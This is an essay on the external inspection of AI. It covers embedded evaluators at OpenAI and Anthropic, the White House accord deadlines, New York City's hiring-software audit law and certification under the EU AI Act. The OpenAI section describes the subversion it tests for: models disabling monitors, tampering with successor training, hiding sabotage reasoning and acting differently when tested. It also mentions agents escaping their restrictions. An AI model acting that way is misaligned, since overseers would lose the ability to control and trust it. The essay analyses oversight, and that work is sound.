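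Goodfire's role is harder to call independent inspection. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though it will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down that much money suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for an inspector to examine a company that might buy it.

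Even OpenAI's narrower terms improve on its earlier ones. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) set out OpenAI's right to approve testers' reports, but Apollo and Transluce now control their own conclusions, subject to redaction.

### Apollo's pilot at OpenAI

Apollo's arrangement is the most detailed example of how an embedded evaluation might work. In September, Apollo had three days to test a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, according to Apollo's summary in *A Science of Scheming*. Under the new pilot, six people have four months.

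Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines the subject as whether models try to subvert the alignment or control of themselves or their successors. A model might, for instance, disable a monitor or tamper with the training of the next model. The team will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert controls.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
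3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Reasoning that leads to it would be detectable.

To check the claim about training, Apollo can examine training data, records of changes that OpenAI made during training, and checkpoints from different stages. It could look for tasks on which a model scored better by getting round a restriction, then see whether later checkpoints did so more often. Outsiders who receive only the final model cannot reconstruct this history. Checking the claim about tests is closer to Apollo's earlier work, but the team can now run its own experiments on unreleased models and compare the results with OpenAI's. For the claim about internal use, the evidence comes from OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged.

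The claim about detectability matters most because the evidence for two of the other claims depends on it. If a model can plan sabotage without leaving readable signs, a clean test or an empty monitoring log is much weaker evidence, and Apollo might have to report low confidence even if it found no subversion.

Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on tests, internal use and detectability. Each will state which questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects the conclusion and the reader's ability to judge it.

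A stricter rule applies to what employees say in conversation, which Apollo may publish only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is partly sensible, because staff can be wrong or speak loosely, and a signed statement puts the company on record. But the company may not want to attest to the most useful thing an employee tells an evaluator. If OpenAI declines, Apollo is allowed to disclose that, so readers would know that something was missing but not what.

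### How the terms compare with proposed standards

Three sets of proposals appeared in September, before most of these terms existed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several AI evaluation organisations that would benefit from more demand for their work. It proposes that evaluators have editorial control, no other significant business with the developer, protection against retaliation, and as much access as the developer's highly privileged employees. It also proposes involving several organisations with different expertise and being open about methods, access and findings.

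OpenAI does well on variety, with four assessors examining different subjects. It also meets part of the demand for openness, because Transluce can raise concerns directly with the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI refused. But the letter would limit redaction to a few interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, whereas Transluce's agreement also allows it for "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an embedded evaluator sees. The access falls well short of the letter's standard. Transluce's account of the terms also mentions no protection against lawsuits, although Transluce works without a fee, so OpenAI cannot threaten to withhold one.

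Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer on access and publication. Accenture would meet the letter's independence condition only if it had no other significant business with Anthropic, which may be difficult for a large consulting firm.

GovAI's paper organises the subject around seven design questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect them, what they publish, and where they can take unresolved concerns. It recommends that evaluators start with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's assessors cover alignment and much of the monitoring. The published scopes give less attention to the restrictions, even though agents escaping their restrictions prompted these evaluations.

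GovAI wants evaluators to receive any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. Under Transluce's terms, OpenAI decides what Transluce receives. GovAI also prefers continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Anthropic's open-ended arrangement fits this preference better than OpenAI's pilots of six weeks and four months, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

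The paper also calls for a named senior employee to answer for the company's response, and for the company to publish which recommendations it will adopt and how. The published terms mostly omit these requirements. The Belfer Center's study found few public responses to earlier outside findings, so the requirements may matter as much as another month of access.

Apollo's proposal, *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), recommends that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo's pilot follows that design closely. The proposal also warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. OpenAI's terms allow Apollo to report a lack of access or resources, but they do not oblige OpenAI to delay or change a model because of what Apollo finds.

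Apollo's pilot roughly matches AAL-2 in duration and technical access, but it covers only one group of risks, and Apollo can interview only approved staff. Transluce's six-week engagement is closer to AAL-1. METR's team at Anthropic could plausibly reach AAL-2 or higher, depending on how much of the company it examines.

### Who may talk to the evaluators

Critics of OpenAI's programme have objected most to assessors' limited contact with staff. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". If someone OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before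 any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. That helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask, but does little for an employee who wants to raise a concern without management present.

This became a practical problem on October 9, when OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

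The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have a legitimate rule about sensitive information, and an employee can break it while doing useful safety work. Outsiders have not seen enough to decide what happened. The effect on inspection depends only partly on what happened, because employees who believe they could be fired for talking to an evaluator will say less. A written rule protecting good-faith disclosures to embedded evaluators would reduce that fear and clarify which disclosures remain forbidden.

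### Objections to embedding

Evaluators who spend months beside a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions or hope for jobs there. Apollo had already done joint research with OpenAI, which makes its team better informed and perhaps less detached. Using several organisations helps because an evaluator that is too lenient risks embarrassment if another finds what it missed. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which would help most if they kept evaluators from joining the company soon after assessing it. Anthropic compares its METR team to resident bank examiners, who face the same risk but work for a public authority, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay.

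The objection to redaction is stronger, although developers do have secrets to protect and the new agreements let evaluators say when a redaction weakens their conclusions. The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Internal models caused the incident at Hugging Face, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce's report about how such models behave. The board committee will see those results, but it is part of the organisation under inspection.

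Developers also have objections. GovAI's paper acknowledges that on-site evaluators may come across secrets unrelated to their work, uncover improprieties that create legal trouble, and take up employees' time. It suggests keeping evaluators physically separate from unrelated projects, limiting what they can take away, and appointing staff to coordinate their requests. These measures are reasonable, but companies can also use supervision to steer evaluators away from problems.

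The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states another objection. METR and Redwood spent six days in OpenAI's offices but could not query the model they were investigating. More material also doesn't help much if the team is too small to read it all. Apollo's use of specific claims addresses part of this objection well, because the team has to say what evidence would count against OpenAI. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a tester, so even good access to a model cannot guarantee that evaluators see how it behaves in use.

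Still, the public has already learned things from outside assessments that it would not otherwise have known. NPR reports that a recent assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development alarmed many people in the field and led some to call for new regulation.

### The December deadline

On December 3 the task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines for the accord's commitments. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027 each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

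The commitment on auditors is weak. The published list does not define a qualified auditor or specify what the auditor must be able to see, and there is no fixed date for finishing the work. A report quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it carries no penalties for a missed date. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If that is right, a company could meet the deadline with a few short pilots.

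The best reply is that a public date still puts pressure on companies that have done less than Anthropic and OpenAI, and that a loose requirement is easier to meet while qualified evaluators are scarce. METR is already working with two of the six signatories. A company can sign a contract in four weeks, but it could hardly recruit and vet a team like Apollo's in that time.

A legal duty could bind developers more firmly than the accord. Illinois's SB 315, which GovAI's paper lists among regulatory requirements that involve outside evaluation, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its safety provisions. Under such a rule, a developer that parted with its auditor after a damaging report would have to find another, whereas under the accord it would face no penalty for not replacing its evaluator.

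## New York City's audit law for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to get an independent bias audit before they use certain software to decide whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Unlike the White House accord with AI companies, the law carries fines. Even so, researchers looking for the audits have found very few.

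### What the law requires

A council member proposed the law in February 2020 and the city enacted it in December 2021, according to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*. It took effect on January 1, 2023. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, was still writing the detailed rules then and did not begin enforcement until July 5.

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to make a prediction or classification about a candidate, such as a score for how well someone fits a job. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the department's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

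1. It relies on the software's output alone.
2. It gives that output more weight than any other criterion.
3. It uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The law does not cover an employer that gives equal weight to a software score and an interview, or one that uses software only to find people who have not yet applied.

Covered employers must have the tool audited every year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers, excludes auditors who work for the employer or the software's vendor, who helped develop or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in either company. The city does not approve auditors, and employers choose and pay their own. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using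 it.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. The law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the real maximum could be much higher.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one group and 25 of 100 from another, the first group's ratio is 1 and the second's is 0.625 (25 per cent divided by 40 per cent). If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median. The law requires these figures for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two,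 but not for age or disability.

American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The second group in the example falls well below 0.8. Local Law 144, however, sets no passing mark. The department confirms in its guide that the law requires no action in response to a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law.

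Even the ratios are less reliable than they look, because many applicants do not state their race or sex. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) studied every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 83 per cent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, 20 more people from the second group applied without stating their group. That group's ratio would be 0.52 if the tool rejected all 20 (25 selected out of 120) and 0.94 if it selected all 20 (45 out of 120).

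Under that extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could test might have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the figure was still 28 per cent.

An auditor can also use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In some of them, the auditor had produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people.

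These audits are much shallower than those proposed for frontier developers. An auditor can meet the law's minimum with a table of past results, without querying the software or seeing how it works. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### The search for audits at 391 employers

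Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023 they asked 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices from 391 employers. Most of the employers came from a list of leading internship providers or had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs. Each student spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not apply for any jobs. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask about anything the students had missed, which turned up two more audits.

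Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, or may have used it in a way the law does not cover. Others may have been unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or keeping a finished audit private. Some may have posted the audit where the students could not find it, or sent notices only to people who applied. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer was supposed to have one. Their study therefore measures how rarely the law produced a public audit, but not how often employers violated it.

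The later search by Gerchick and colleagues had a similar result. In hundreds of hours of searching, they found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report they cite found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software may fall outside the law, and some of the companies may not hire in New York, but the gap is still very large.

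### The Comptroller's review of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in a review published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for information and complaints. They also repeated the department's check of 32 companies.

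Three-quarters of the test calls about hiring software never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Both work for DCI Consulting, which performs these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

The department had found one problem among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way employers had published the results. Some companies may have had more than one potential violation, and nobody has established how many were real. The sample probably made compliance look better than it was, because the department took the 32 companies from researchers' lists of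 employers that had already published audits and did not check any that had published nothing.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources forced it to rely mainly on complaints. The point about resources is fair, because the same agency enforces consumer law for the whole city. The lack of evidence is less persuasive, because the department relied mainly on a complaint system that was losing most of the test calls. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

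Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller later concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's view seems more convincing, at least for reviewing public documents, because the department had already reviewed the 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

### Why the law produced so few audits

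Employers' freedom to decide whether the law applies to them is probably the biggest cause. Two employers can use the same software, and only the one that says it gives the software's score more weight than any other factor needs an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered Wright and colleagues' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool.

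This freedom was partly a result of lobbying. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, analysed 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts. Vendors and hiring platforms objected that the law was too broad and burdensome. One platform wanted the rules to allow audits by internal teams, and one vendor complained about the ten-day notice period. Civil society groups, including some the researchers belonged to, expected employers to use the words "substantially assist" to declare themselves exempt and wanted them removed, but the words stayed in the rules.

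The vendors were reasonably concerned that a very broad law could require a yearly audit of software that has little effect on who gets a job. But the city could have addressed this by listing the functions that need an audit, such as scoring or ranking applicants. It is much easier to check whether a tool scores applicants than how much weight a manager gives the score.

Relying on complaints makes this worse because rejected applicants, who have the strongest reason to complain, rarely know whether software scored them. An employer that ignores the law won't tell them.

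Publishing a bad result also carries a legal risk. A ratio below 0.8 could lead to a lawsuit or draw the attention of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and no federal rule protects an employer that published the figure because a city required it. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.8.

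They suggest that a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the city's fine, because a discrimination case could cost far more. But the one settlement they cite was for $365,000, less than the city's maximum yearly fine for a single violation. The low chance of being caught probably matters more than the size of the fine.

It is less clear how far employers hide bad results. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fail that test. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of audits. Both findings can be true because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and the later sample was larger. But the later finding shows that many companies were willing to publish at least one poor figure.

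Auditors also depend on data that the employer may not have. Most employers rent their software from a vendor, and the law doesn't require anything of vendors. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors withheld data to protect trade secrets or sensitive information, and that confidentiality agreements made data harder to get. One auditor said that getting vendors to cooperate was one of the biggest obstacles to compliance. Vendors are right to protect applicants' personal details, but an auditor needs only anonymous records of each applicant's group and result. Requiring vendors to supply those records would remove most of the problem, though the city may not have been able to do so because many vendors are based elsewhere.

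Data quality is another weakness. One client had no record of applicants' sex and assumed an even split between men and women. An auditor admitted that it would be easy to choose records that gave "stellar results", but said they would not do so. Some employers also had another internal department do the audit, which the city's guide forbids.

Employers could fairly object that the law covers only software. They don't have to publish the same ratios for human recruiters, so a company whose software scores 0.75 may look worse than one whose managers are more biased. Wright and colleagues recommend requiring figures for both, which would also help applicants decide whether to ask for a human reviewer.

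### Changes in 2026

The city now has more capacity to enforce the law. Sam Levine, formerly head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner early in the year, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given it more money and staff. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their hiring tools. But most of the priorities it describes concern prices, subscriptions and customer service. In a speech shortly before an October council hearing on AI, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

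New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirement for employers.

Connecticut borrowed from New York's law but left out the audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that from October 2027 Connecticut employers must tell applicants and workers about the software, and that courts may consider an employer's testing for bias in discrimination cases. This gives employers a legal reason to test their tools, whereas in New York a published test can be used against them. But Connecticut doesn't require the tests to be independent, and employers can keep them private.

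### Whether hiring software was too new to inspect

Employers were already using software to sort applications in the 1990s, and by the mid-2010s vendors were selling tools that scored candidates with machine learning. These newer tools had been in use for most of a decade when enforcement began, and simpler ones for much longer. Frontier chatbots had outside testers almost from the start, so hiring software received less inspection despite being older, which is the opposite of what the recency explanation predicts.

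Wright and colleagues did their study only a few months after enforcement began, when the audit requirement was still new, so their count alone isn't enough to judge whether audits are spreading with time. If they were, most employers that published an audit in 2023 should have published another in 2024. Gerchick and colleagues could find a successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other employers may have stopped using the software.

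A lack of methods is not a good explanation either, because regulators had used the four-fifths rule for decades and the calculation takes only a few divisions. There is also little sign that a shortage of auditors held employers back. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing organisations, and one auditor told Groves and colleagues that the first hurdle was clients asking whether an audit was worth the money.

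The legal explanation fits better. The same software at the same age needs an audit when it is used for some jobs in New York, but not for jobs elsewhere. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city. The law led some companies to publish audits, but most could avoid the duty by deciding that the law did not apply to them, with little risk that anyone would check.

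## Certification bodies under the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require companies that sell hiring software to manage its risks, check its training data and allow for human oversight, but each company will judge for itself whether it has complied. New York, by contrast, makes employers hire an outside auditor for such software but sets no standard that the software must meet. Under the Act, only some AI systems will need outside approval before sale, usually from a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to certify products. Most notified bodies are private firms, such as Germany's TÜV companies, and they were certifying lifts and medical devices long before the Act.

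The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it cannot yet show how well AI certification works. It is better evidence on whether a legal duty leads people to become inspectors or cannot take effect until inspectors are available.

### How a high-risk system is assessed

The provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, starts by working out the system's risk class. The Act bans a few uses, requires disclosure for some others, and leaves most AI unregulated. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I. It can also be high-risk because Annex III lists its use under one of eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education,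 employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

A provider may conclude that a system in one of these eight areas is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow clerical task. The provider must then document its reasons, register the system in an EU database, and show the reasons to authorities on request. This is a clear improvement on New York, where an employer can decide that the audit law does not apply without telling anyone. A system that profiles people, such as software that ranks job applicants, cannot use the EU exemption.

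The provider of a high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The Act states these requirements in general terms, and harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to meet the requirements.

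Finally, under internal control, the provider checks the result itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the one-page procedure. The provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as those documents describe. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. This is self-certification, and no outsider sees the evidence unless an authority later asks for it.

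An examination by a notified body is far more demanding. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the main steps:

1. The provider submits its technical documentation and a description of its quality management system.
2. The notified body examines how the company designs, tests and corrects its systems.
3. It studies the documentation of the particular system, with full access to the data used for training and testing. It can demand more tests, and can run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory.
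4. If nothing else settles the matter, it can examine the trained model, including its parameters.
5. It issues or refuses a certificate, and returns for periodic audits.

The right to examine a model's parameters amounts to white-box access, which few evaluators of frontier models have. But the notified body must exhaust other methods before requesting access to the model, and a cautious body may never request it.

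A provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned and documented in advance do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning after sale. This exemption is sensible for small adjustments, but it makes the inspector's judgement of the original plan very important.

### Three examples

The European Commission's *Article 43* assigns each kind of system to a procedure. The table applies it, as amended in 2026, to three systems.

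| System | Why it is high-risk | Who assesses it | Duty begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | Employment use in Annex III | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Face recognition that identifies people in a stadium crowd | Biometric use in Annex III | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | Medical device that already needs outside certification | A notified body | August 2, 2028 |

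The Act never requires an outside body to assess a hiring system, however badly the system might treat applicants. The same is true of every use under seven of the eight headings in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, including safety components in electricity and water networks. The Act therefore lets providers in some critical domains certify their own systems, although other laws may require separate checks.

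A provider of a biometric system must use a notified body if no suitable standard or official substitute exists, or if the provider has followed only part of one. Once complete standards are available, a provider that follows them can choose internal control instead, so finishing the standards will reduce the legal demand for inspectors. Where a system for the police or immigration authorities needs an outside assessment, a public authority does it instead of a private firm.

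The medical AI system gets an outside inspection because European device law already required one. The notified body adds the AI Act's requirements to its existing examination, so the manufacturer does not need two certificates. (In the United States, a federal agency reviews devices itself.) Simple devices that manufacturers may certify themselves do not become high-risk under this route merely because they contain AI.

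For other products in Annex I, such as toys, a manufacturer may already be able to avoid outside assessment by following standards. The 2026 amendments confirm that adding AI does not remove this option, as long as the manufacturer also applies standards covering the AI requirements. Fewer products will therefore need a notified body than the phrase "high-risk" suggests.

### The Digital Omnibus and its critics

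The EU changed the timetable in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These are the dates that matter most for inspection:

| Date | What applies | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Rules on notified bodies; duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce the duties for general-purpose models | Unchanged |
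| December 2, 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies from other fields to apply for designation under the Act | None |
| August 2, 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in products under Annex I | August 2, 2027 |

According to the regulation, the rules were delayed mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. Its reasoning is that applying the rules without them would raise companies' costs by more than keeping the original dates could justify.

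The standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. That first standard covers quality management, so it would not by itself let a biometric provider avoid using a notified body. Avoiding one depends on standards for the system's own properties.

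The delay drew objections well before it became law. In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society groups opposed the Commission's wider package of digital reforms as a retreat on fundamental rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported simplification but were concerned about postponing the core rules while AI was changing quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency.

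I find the case for delay strongest for biometric systems. Without standards, every provider of these systems would have needed a notified body in August 2026, when there may have been none able to do the work. The case is weaker for hiring software, because internal control doesn't require a notified body. Those providers also lacked standards, but they could have begun with duties that were already clear, such as keeping records and documenting how they tested for bias. A shorter delay for these duties would have given authorities something to inspect.

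An exemption for existing systems could matter as much as the new dates. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then, it can keep selling identical units without certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to release a system shortly before the deadline and then avoid major improvements. Software that changes often will probably lose the exemption sooner than machines with built-in AI.

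### Too few inspectors, and too few people to approve them

The number of notified bodies designated under the AI Act is uncertain but probably small. Article 35 of the Act requires the European Commission to keep a public list. National authorities, however, must describe each body's competence using a set of codes that became law only on July 27, 2026. Eleven codes cover AI under different product laws, three cover biometric systems, and eight cover types of technology, such as image analysis or generative AI. A body that is competent to check a scanner's image analysis is therefore not automatically allowed to certify a system built on a language model. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) examines how the choice of assessment procedure affects the requirements that these bodies must meet.

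A national authority must also approve each body. *Notification*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the authority verifies the body and then officially informs the Commission and the other member states. Until that happens, the body cannot certify anything under the Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states were late in appointing these authorities, so bodies seeking approval there had no authority to assess them.

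Germany has the largest economy in the EU and a long tradition of technical inspection, but it was also late. Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. According to *KI-MIG*, a statement from TÜV-Verband, the association of German inspection companies, the law setting up German supervision passed the upper house only in July 2026. The association welcomed the law and asked the government to build up supervision and the designation process quickly. Its members would earn fees from certification, but the request is still reasonable.

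Staffing is harder to compare. The Act requires member states to report every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and people, but it sets no minimum number of inspectors. Data Protection Report (2026), a legal blog, notes that national enforcement can begin only once a member state has set up its authority. That matters most for self-certified systems, because the authority may be the first outsider to see the evidence. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports that critics in Europe, including an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, have faulted the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

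The Omnibus tries to speed up designation. An organisation that seeks designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and undergo one assessment, where the product law has such a procedure. Bodies already designated under product laws can also temporarily assess AI in those products, if their existing designation covered certain requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for full designation by January 28, 2028, about six months before the duty for products begins, which leaves little time to process applications if many arrive late.

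The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, will depend on the same firms. The Omnibus makes it responsible for certain pre-sale assessments, such as those of biometric systems built on the provider's own general-purpose model. But the Commission must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. The Commission therefore becomes answerable for the assessments without any inspectors being added.

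### What happened with medical devices

The EU has already tried to expand this kind of inspection with its 2017 medical device regulation. The regulation followed a scandal over breast implants that the French company PIP had filled with industrial silicone. A notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system, but PIP hid the silicone during audits it knew were coming. The new regulation required unannounced audits, demanded more clinical evidence, and made every notified body reapply for designation.

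The first body obtained its new designation in January 2019, 16 months before the rules were due to apply. The EU postponed that date by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and notified bodies had issued fewer than 2,000 certificates. Obtaining a certificate commonly took more than a year. It could cost tens of thousands of euros, an expense that was hardest on small manufacturers and on devices with few buyers.

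Manufacturers still had to replace more than 20,000 certificates from the old system, most of them by May 2024. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers that met certain conditions until the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. It feared that hospitals would otherwise lose devices they needed.

About 50 bodies had eventually been designated under the EU's medical device regulation by 2025. Team-NB's *Member list on August 4th, 2026* (2026), from the notified bodies' European association, includes large international firms such as BSI, DEKRA and DNV, which are obvious candidates to certify AI. But most of the designated bodies had already inspected devices for years, and had to meet higher standards and hire more staff. To certify AI, they must also learn a new subject.

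Many manufacturers also contributed to the shortage by applying late or sending incomplete documents, and notified bodies complained about both. Each extension relieved a real backlog, but companies also learned from it that they could safely wait. The 2023 extension sensibly addressed this by giving extra time only to manufacturers that applied for certification by an earlier date. The AI Act sets such an interim deadline for existing notified bodies but not for providers, who could all apply in the last few months.

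Some companies and regulatory specialists object that medical AI now faces two overlapping sets of rules. RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports that panellists at an industry conference wanted a simpler framework for AI in healthcare products. In December 2025, the Commission had proposed removing medical devices from the AI Act's direct requirements and regulating their AI through device law. The Omnibus made that change for machinery but not for medical devices. If it were made for medical devices too, device law would still require outside certification. However, inspectors might pay less attention to problems specific to AI, such as unrepresentative training data, unless the device rules covered them equally well.

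Notified bodies might also use AI to process their own paperwork faster, which RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments* discusses. AI could help find gaps in a long technical file, but it would help less with deciding whether the evidence is good enough, where capacity is scarcest.

### External evaluation of general-purpose models

Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Since August 2025 the Act has imposed separate duties on the providers of these models. The duties are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk", a class that includes most frontier models. Providers of models in this class must evaluate them and reduce the risks. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how they can do so.

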